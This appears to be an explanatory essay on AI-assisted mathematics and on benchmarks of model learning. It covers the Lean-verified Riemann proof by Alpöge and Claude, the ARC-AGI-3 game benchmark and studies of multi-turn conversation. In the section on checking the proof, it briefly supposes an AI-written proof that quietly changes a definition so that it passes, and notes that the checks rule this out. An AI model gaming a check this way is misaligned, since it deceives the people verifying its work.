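Quanta Magazine contrasted this work with OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. Alpöge made repeated attempts with Claude over about six weeks, and his expertise played a major role in getting closer to the result. As a student, he had planned to work on the hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting".

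The work resembles Tao's two collaborators more than his jumping machines. OpenAI's argument fell well short of the Riemann hypothesis, but it gave Alpöge somewhere to start. Multiplicity two did not prove the hypothesis either, but he and Claude learned from it what to try next. Both are useful partial progress in the sense Tao had in mind. The starting point may even have come from a single prompt at OpenAI, in which case a mathematician at one company saw how to use partial progress that another company's AI had made in a single attempt.

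Tao's complaint, though, was that the machines themselves don't find handholds. Alpöge says that he himself recognised Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument and chose the setting that made multiplicity possible. His statement doesn't explain how Claude kept track of the work over six weeks. Claude could search some record of it, which is how it compiled the dates, but Alpöge may have done much of the remembering himself by putting the important findings back into his prompts.

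Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, when it was working with Sumner, who is not a mathematician. This is some evidence that Alpöge was necessary. Claude abandoned an approach based on a "theta tower", a sequence of theta lifts, and marked it "no escape". It also abandoned approaches from the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and automorphic forms, and from Iwasawa theory, a way of studying infinite towers of number systems. The November proof uses tools from both, so Claude knew of several relevant tools three months earlier but did not find a way to combine them.

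But the August and November uses of theta lifts may have little in common, and Alpöge's involvement wasn't the only change. He had OpenAI's argument to start from and may have had a stronger model. Persiflage wrote that Alpöge had probably been more adept than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems, but could not tell how much of this came from skill rather than better models and more computing. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds the proof in a book and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison wrongly implied a lack of agency, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

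The last part of the work is better evidence that Claude can build on its own results. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he could hardly have directed in detail an argument he did not fully understand. To get from multiplicity two to the complete proof, Claude had to connect a large amount of existing theory to the new construction and formalize all of it in Lean. This work looks cumulative, but without logs we can't tell how often Claude went wrong or how it recovered.

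A better test would be to give the same model OpenAI's argument and the sign argument, but no further help. If it reached theta lifts on its own, Alpöge's later guidance would have saved time but not been essential. If it failed repeatedly, then succeeded once someone suggested automorphic forms, his choice of setting would look decisive. Nobody appears to have tried this, and after November it would require a model that had not been exposed to the proof.

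### What Tao had expected

Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. gentic.news' *Terence Tao on AI and Mathematics* reported that Tao thought the answer might come from a "collaboration we can't yet imagine" between people and AI. In October he reportedly guessed that a proof might arrive around 2050.

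His view of what a proof would need has held up well. Alpöge and Claude connected Stepanov's method of counting solutions to chains of theta lifts, and the finished proof draws on a wide range of existing theory. According to Quanta, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that it used the full power of the modern Langlands programme. He expected the proof to take time to digest, but noted that in this case people at least had a human author to ask.

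The date was wrong by more than twenty years, and most other forecasters were wrong too. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, and it answered 0.05%.

We can infer little from the missed date about whether models jump or climb. Tao could have underestimated how quickly models would learn to build on partial progress, how high they would soon be able to jump, or how much a specialist could achieve with them. The six weeks of work with Alpöge are evidence against higher jumps being the whole explanation, but they are quite compatible with Tao having underestimated what a specialist could achieve.

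### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Claude's attempts to write a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called "slop". The first theorem began by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. Alpöge therefore released only the Lean code, which fills 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*.

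Eight days before the release, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and certified the proof as correct:

- **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined carefully.
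- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found that they matched. This rules out a proof that quietly changes a definition to make the problem easier.
- **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

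Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no other unproved assumptions. An independent checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

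None of these checks requires anybody to understand the argument. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In his view, Conrad was still thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

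## What mathematicians have learned from the Riemann proof

In Tao's picture, a climber who reaches a handhold helps others up to it. Checks of the Lean code established within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Almost every mathematician already believed that and wanted to know why it was true. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), an essay on the work that followed the announcement, quotes Buzzard as saying in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

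Mathematicians wanted an explanation of the proof. When Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist who works on automorphic forms, gave a talk about it on 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into the department's main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What people could explain by early December

In his illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Bartosz Naskręcki divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate is that certain sums over primes, taken up to *x*, never exceed their predicted values by much more than √*x*. It has to hold only in some stretches of numbers. A stretch that begins at 10,000 ends at a million, and there are others like it arbitrarily far out. The other two steps use this limit to rule out zeros to the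 right of the centre line and then to the left.

Naskręcki describes the last two steps as well understood. The first step contains all the chains of theta lifts and nearly all the difficulty. Most of what people could explain in early December therefore resembled mathematics they already knew.

Rubinstein got further with the estimate. Two days after the announcement, he had a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. It works through the simplest case in full. For the general case, it reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. McBurnett also lists a 45-page outline by Rubinstein and a 73-page reconstruction by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, both of which appeared by the end of November.

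| Version of the proof | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | A complete proof with almost no comments |
| Compact Lean edition | 76,000 lines | A complete proof in as little code as possible |
| Readable Lean edition | 300,000 lines | A complete proof with notes and a reading guide |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Ordinary mathematics that depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
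| Adriazola's reconstruction | 73 pages | Ordinary mathematics, with a list of the steps it takes on trust |

All the complete versions are in Lean, and all the ones in ordinary mathematical language have gaps.

### Taking a Lean proof apart

Hardly anybody could read 17 million lines of code, but people can experiment on a Lean proof in ways they can't with a paper. For example, they can assume the hard estimate without proof, as in a proof-sketch on Prove2Me, and have Lean check the rest. Naskręcki's guide includes two examples of this. They confirm where the difficulty is, and a reader who only wants to know how the hypothesis follows from the estimate can ignore the theta lifts.

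People can also delete parts of the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reported that a volunteer project called rh-trim tried this in the first few days. The volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including a good deal of established theory that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. But when the volunteers used software to find all the code the main theorems don't rely on, they could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

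Software can easily find a lemma that nothing uses, but it is harder for it to find one that the proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose a proof needs a fact about the number 2 and gets it from a theorem about all whole numbers, which takes fifty files to prove. All fifty files are in use, so the software keeps them, even if one line of arithmetic would have been enough.

Three days after the announcement, Alpöge admitted that the figure of 250,000 pages for Claude's written version of the proof had been a joke, and that he had stretched the document because he found big numbers funny. The real length was about 60,000 pages. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", he added (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

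Sernau's team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the code for the Riemann proof instead of trimming it, and eliminated more than 99% of it within five days of the announcement. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine. The reduction is impressive, although some of it must reflect how carelessly Alpöge and Claude had put the original together. The shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow, since the readable edition needs about four times as much code as the compact one, not counting comments.

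Rewriting can teach people something even if they never read the first version. Mathematicians often revise a finished proof heavily, pulling out lemmas and definitions. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind published four versions of one proof about factorisation, and Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that the changes between them, and the reasons for those changes, are illuminating. The versions of the Riemann proof allow a similar comparison. A construction that remains after several independent rewrites is probably essential, while one dropped in the first rewrite probably only reflected how Claude found the proof.

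### Brute force or new ideas

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, examines how much of mathematics the proof draws on. With Claude's help, Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields. He then assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields, mostly using the names of the files and the results in them. People and AI found the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result, and people alone found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

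He calculated the effective number of fields each proof covers and the share of links between its steps that connect two different fields. A proof with its steps split equally between two fields has an effective number of 2, and one with nearly all its steps in a single field has barely more than 1. The Riemann proof had the highest values for both measures, with an effective number of 12 and 29% of its links connecting different fields.

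Zador compares this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. He argues that every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. In his view, only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all the branches at once.

The map is weak evidence for that comparison because it shows the finished proof and none of the search that led to it. A proof planned across twelve fields would look the same as one found by luck. Zador, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, acknowledges that the sorting is also rough. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a separate map of the code, uses a different automatic classifier, whose label for a file matches a language model's only about half the time. A formal proof also has to supply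 any theory that Mathlib lacks, while a paper would just cite it, so some of the twelve fields may reflect gaps in the library. A map of the compact edition would help show how many fields the argument needs.

The comparison with Deep Blue also doesn't fit what is known of the discovery, because Alpöge's choice of setting had greatly narrowed the search. He also insists that there were new ideas. He described one of the two ideas he started from as "already new and shocking", and this seems to be the sign argument, which he sketched in a footnote. If other experts confirm that argument, they will have a new and, by his account, very simple way to prove Weil's and Deligne's theorems, and they won't need to understand theta lifts to use it.

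This is compatible with Zador's view that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The proof's originality may lie in the connection it makes between existing areas, the other possibility Tao raised in March. A search could find such a connection too. Calling the search brute force does little to settle whether people can learn from what it found.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Mathematicians often explain what they want from a proof by quoting William Thurston, a Fields medallist who wrote in 1994 that the measure of their success is whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. He was partly responding to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from people's desire to understand it, and had little to do with doubts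 about whether it was correct.

Avigad's example of the difference goes back to the ancient mathematician Diophantus. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares (4 + 1 and 9 + 4), and so is their product, 65. The product of any two such numbers is also a sum of two squares. One proof multiplies out (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) and rearranges the result into (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)². Anyone who knows school algebra can check this proof, but it doesn't explain why the rearrangement works.

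The other proof uses the Gaussian integers. The norm of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The norm of 2 + *i* is 5, and the norm of 3 + 2*i* is 13. Multiplying the two gives 4 + 7*i*, whose norm is 16 + 49 = 65. Multiplying 2 + *i* by 3 − 2*i* instead gives 8 − *i*, whose norm is 64 + 1 = 65. A reader of this proof can see why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, and has learned a method that works on other problems.

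Avigad concludes that a theory of understanding should describe abilities. One is the ability to justify each step of a proof, but he cites Henri Poincaré's observation that mathematicians also want to know why the steps come in that order. The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris go further and hold that understanding a proof requires being able to reconstruct a rational process that could have led to it.

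Lean can verify every step of the Riemann proof, though no person can. People can partly explain why the steps come in the order they do. The analogy with Stepanov's method explains the purpose of the long chain of theta lifts, but it does not explain why the lifts work as the analogy requires, which is the question the thirteen hypotheses concern.

Within ten days of the announcement, the AI company Axiom extended the proof's method to versions of the hypothesis for families of larger number systems, assuming three theorems from the published literature. This is remarkably quick for a proof that nobody could explain, and it's the best evidence so far that the proof contains something others can build on. But it's better evidence of what a company with AI tools can do with the code than of what its mathematicians understand.

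Avigad wants his account of abilities to apply to students, experts, neural networks and communities alike. If Claude helped to shorten the proof by a factor of more than two hundred, and Axiom could extend it, then on his account some understanding of the proof exists, at least in the people and machines taken together. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede set a stricter standard. In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), they distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. They argue that in the past nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas that made it true. They were writing about Navier–Stokes, where they thought OpenAI had supplied an answer but possibly not a solution.

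Two months later, De Toffoli and Duede applied the distinction to Alpöge and Claude's proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. "Empty" seems too strong for a proof that others could shorten and extend within ten days. De Toffoli and Duede do accept that formal proof is valuable because it provides certainty. *After Math* gives an example of the opposite failure, in which Thurston himself announced a major insight about three-dimensional spaces without complete proofs, and critics worried that this would block other people's work instead of inspiring it.

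### A proxy for understanding

In September, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists objected to companies using major problems as a benchmark. It came out of a week of discussions among the medallists. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely, but more than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the reasoning behind a joint warning by 25 Fields medalists. Famous problems served as landmarks because solving one usually required a new insight, method or concept. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it could go into a textbook, which might take decades. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for understanding. The signatories warned that companies were now optimizing the proxy, and that producing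 true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. Hurried announcements also left too little time to write a proper paper and credit earlier work.

Tao had made the argument at greater length that summer in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then adds one requirement after another. The solutions also have to be correct, clearly written and accepted by other mathematicians. In the last stage, which he calls canonicalization, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and becomes part of the standard theory. He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. AI tools depend on it, since they learn from theories that people have refined over centuries.

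Tao warned in August that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and three months later they did. Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof in about six weeks and the Lean community verified it in a day, but the later stages, such as explaining it, have barely begun. Tao wants mathematicians to get less recognition for being the first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking results.

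Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT make a similar case in an essay that McBurnett quotes. They compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money and is suddenly visited by strangers who can make gold. They think credit should now go to explaining and teaching, which have traditionally brought mathematicians little of it. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

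### Digesting proofs afterwards

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thought people could reach that understanding after the proof as well as before. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, which has a proof thousands of pages long that no single mathematician can fully absorb. He thought an AI's proof might also need "a village of mathematicians" to interpret it, and didn't see that as necessarily a flaw.

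The comparison is weakened by a difference in authorship. Nobody could absorb the whole classification, but each part had human authors who presumably understood it and could answer questions. Some parts of the Riemann proof never had such an author, so the village would at first have only Claude to ask about them.

The Unique Games proof is better evidence for Nguyen's view, since Moshkovitz and her colleagues could explain its new code within a month. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the paper and got one, according to a message that theHigherGeometer quoted in October. According to the same message, people will eventually produce enlightening accounts of AI proofs, but this "will take time".

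AI tools are also good at finding where an argument fails. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that he had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis. A journal might have taken years to establish that. But it is harder to judge whether someone has explained an idea well than whether they have found an error, and Tao calls the record of current AI tools at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed". The tools tend to spell out trivial steps at length and hurry through the interesting ones.

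Tao also worries about explanations that are too smooth. When a person writes up a proof, an apology or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the author struggled. Tao's essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, with the notes Tao made on it as a young and very frustrated reader. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and later he sought them out. An AI-written guide might spare readers that struggle and teach them less, though readers who would otherwise face 76,000 lines of Lean would probably still welcome one.

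The number of proofs may be the bigger obstacle for Nguyen's reply. Several of the leading experts on the Unique Games problem spent most of October working to understand the paper on it, and OpenAI had released 371 other sets of results the same day as that paper.

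## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

A game can record every move a model makes, whereas a finished proof seldom shows how the model found it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched it in March 2026 to compare how efficiently AI systems and people learn something new.

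*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Players should need only basic ideas about objects, geometry and physics. The prompt contains little more than an instruction to win and the format for replies. The model finds out that it has done something right when the next level appears.

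### One game from level to level

In the game ls20, the player has to reach a goal that opens only when the key, a figure in the lower left corner of the screen, matches the figure on the goal. The key can take six shapes, four colours and four orientations, for 96 combinations. Stepping on certain floor tiles rotates the key or changes its colour or shape.

Level 1 requires one rotation and level 2 requires three. Level 2 also introduces pellets that top up the player's limited supply of moves, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes an early version of the game. Level 3 adds colour changes and level 4 adds shape changes. On level 5 the player has to change all three properties, which takes seven steps in total, and anyone who hasn't learned what each tile does faces a long search.

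In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) counted moves by running recorded games through the game's own code. They compared six people who finished all seven levels with four plays by an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

| Level | Changes the key needs | Actions, people | Actions, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 turn | 13–39 | 21–46 |
| 2 | 3 turns | 45–475 | 45–107 |
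| 3 | 2 turns, 1 colour | 43–128 | 78–160 |
| 4 | 3 colour, 1 shape | 50–85 | 66–111 (three plays) |
| 5 | 2 turns, 3 colour, 2 shape | 49–144 | 152 (one play) |

From level 2 onwards, the median person needs between 55 and 67 actions per level, even though the puzzles get more complicated, while the model's counts keep rising. People seem to be reusing what they learned on the early levels, and the model seems to be relearning some of it, though four plays is a small sample.

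A player can finish level 1 with the wrong idea. In another play, the model noticed a flash when the key matched the goal, but thought it had collected the plus-shaped tile like a coin. Under both that theory and the correct one, the goal would now open, so walking to it could not show which was right. The model corrected itself nine replies later. In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player tested this earlier, by turning the key again before entering the goal. Aioanei and colleagues suggest a drive to understand as one explanation, but note that the recordings don't reveal anybody's motives.

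### What wasted actions cost

The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed.

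Suppose a game has five levels and an agent finishes three. It matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and three times as many on level 3. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅑)/15, or about 12%. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for an hour between two actions, or write a simulator of the game, without losing points.

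To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and each person could attempt a given game only once. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people had finished every level, so its claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that most people can. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished the game r11l, but only 6 of 13 finished ls20 and 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

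The baseline drew complaints as soon as the benchmark came out. A commenter in lairv's Hacker News thread, *ARC-AGI-3*, relayed the objection that the foundation was comparing models with the second-best person on each level and squaring the difference. In April the foundation switched to the median of the people who completed each level, because a single lucky run could distort the old baseline. Scores rose by about half a percentage point. The foundation kept the squaring, arguing that a linear score would give half the credit to a player who needed twice as many actions and would not distinguish near-human play from much worse play.

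*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the score penalises exploration heavily. This matters in a test of learning, because a curious player should step on the tile a second time. But the people whose play set the baseline were exploring too, so an AI loses points only if it explores more than they did.

### From under 1% to 100%

Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, but by December one had scored 100%. The scores that follow are for the 55 games the foundation holds back to test commercial models.

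| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Launch | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| Launch | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| Launch | Grok-4.20 | 0.1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
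| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December results are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The model plays without tools in both columns, which differ in what it retains between moves. With the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The other setup, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses older material when the context fills up.

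Other systems have the model write code. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) gave models a complete log of their moves and let them write Python scripts to search it. With Claude Opus 5, their agent cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 99.95%. With the older Opus 4.7, it scored 47%, while the same model had scored 0.18% on the hidden games with the standard harness. Not all of that difference comes from the code, because the public games are easier. The foundation doesn't count public scores, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

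The foundation also ran a competition in which systems had to play hidden games on a single graphics processor without internet access. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents use a model that was not trained on the test games. They test theories with short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files.

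### How runs go wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays by two models that scored below 1%. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets until the run ended.

In another game, ar25, Opus discovered at step 227 that a mirror's axis can move, which was the important new rule of level 2. It then drifted into made-up rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 more often failed to settle on any theory. It mistook ls20 for the arcade game Breakout, and in ar25 it named the mirror effect but remained unsure whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. These runs fit Tao's description of the jumping machines well, since the models found useful ideas but did not hold on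 to them.

Aioanei and colleagues saw milder versions of the same failures in a stronger system. On level 3 of ls20, the system noticed the new colour tile in all four plays, but in three of them it walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. In the one play where it finished level 5, it turned the key 19 times when two turns would have been enough.

The best agents fail less often and in a different way. Wu and colleagues tracked what happened to each script when a level ended, across seven runs with models of varying strength. The agents abandoned 74% of their scripts but often kept the rules those scripts contained. In one game, the agent built its simulator for level 6 by keeping five functions that described the rules and replacing four that were specific to level 5. The agents' most damaging mistake was to reuse a number from the previous level that was no longer correct.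 One agent prevented this by rewriting its script so that it would not run until the number was supplied again.

A replay shows how a run failed, but not whether it was bound to fail. Aioanei and colleagues took four failed runs, restored the board and the conversation at a chosen point in each, and let the model continue ten times from there. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations, with no help and nothing new in its context. Much of what looks like a model stubbornly holding a wrong theory may therefore be bad luck in a single run.

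### Disputes about memory, tools and eyesight

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the standard harness made the company's model forget. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

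The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind if they were available to every customer and the tester stated the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies would be less even. The foundation has published both kinds of score since September. That prompted the opposite complaint, in Constantin's (2026) headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the provider adapter contains no information about the games. It only returns the model's own earlier thoughts to it, and a person who lost her train of thought after every move would also play badly.

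The two setups also come close to the removal test for retention, because the same model plays the same games with and without a record of its reasoning. Few results in mathematics test reuse so directly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model at its "high" setting scored 99.9% with the record, at a cost of $18,817, and 54.8% without it, at a cost of $40,705. This is also nearly a matched-budget comparison, except that the higher-scoring run cost less than half as much.

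The comparison is imperfect. Between moves, the model loses unfinished plans as well as the more interesting discoveries about the rules. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. On the other hand, the standard harness still lets the model keep notes, and it would presumably do even worse with no record at all.

The foundation still excludes software that people have built for these games from its official leaderboard, arguing that scores achieved with it partly reflect the designer's intelligence. As evidence, the technical report cites results from a Duke University harness that lets a model use code to examine its past moves. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the score was 0% with or without it.

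Models receive each frame as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that their performance depends more on perception than on planning. The foundation responds to this kind of objection by pointing out that Opus played tr87 almost perfectly from those frames, so the format can't be what stops it. This shows that the frames are readable, at least with the help of code, but not that models always read them correctly. In six of the eight serious errors that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the model had found a useful rule but then misread or miscalculated evidence it already had. Advising it to check its work did not help. Telling it the fact it had missed usually improved its next move, but a broader package of such help made no detectable difference to scores over whole games.

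Of the four signs, the benchmark best isolates adaptation, specifically adaptation to an environment. Random play almost never gets past the opening levels, and with its reasoning retained, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It could hardly have done that without using the result of one move to choose the next. Some of the games may have been less new to it than the designers intended. The foundation suspects that developers trained earlier models on large numbers of puzzles resembling its previous benchmarks, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have since done the same with games. A model trained that way would still have to find out which of the rules it knows apply to a given game.

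The benchmark cannot test whether a model finds useful partial progress for itself, because the designers have already divided each game into levels, put them in a helpful order and made the game signal when the player finishes one. Tao's climbers, by contrast, have to find their own holds without being told when they have reached one. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

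## Working through a problem in conversation

Tao's two mathematicians could respond to each other, while a model playing a game responds only to the game. Working with a person is a harder test of adaptation than playing a game, because people leave out details, change their minds and make mistakes.

Researchers have mostly studied this with a method that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues introduced in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took about 600 tasks, such as writing a short program, querying a database or solving a school maths problem, from existing tests and split each task into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

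### A snowball fight in five messages

In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The task is to work out how long it will take him to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages explain that he is preparing to fight his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably say three hours. It then has to replace the rate of 20 an hour with 12. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might add 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra time.

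The 15 models in the experiment scored 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. Rewording the tasks did not cause the drop, since the models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in a single message. The longer conversations also gave the models an advantage on tasks with a right answer, because they could guess several times and the conversation ended as soon as they got it right.

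Splitting a task into just two pieces lowered the performance of the two models the team tested this way. But translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no clear drop, presumably because a new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, while the melting changes the whole answer.

### Ability and reliability

A lower average score can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it still can but succeeds less often. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to distinguish these two cases. They defined a model's aptitude on a task as its 90th percentile score, roughly its best result, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores.

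Suppose a model gets ten tasks in a single message and always solves nine of them, for an average of 90%. When the information arrives in pieces, its average falls to 60%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| What the model does with the pieces | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves six tasks and never solves the other four | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, and never solves the tenth | 60% | 90% | 90 |

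The real results were closer to the second row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but in many runs they made an early assumption and never recovered from it.

The team therefore advised people whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation. This is good advice for using a model that can solve a problem in one go but can't build on earlier work. GPT-4o, for example, solved 91% of tasks when it got the information as a list in a new conversation, but only 77% when a user repeated it all at the end of a long conversation that also contained the model's earlier answers.

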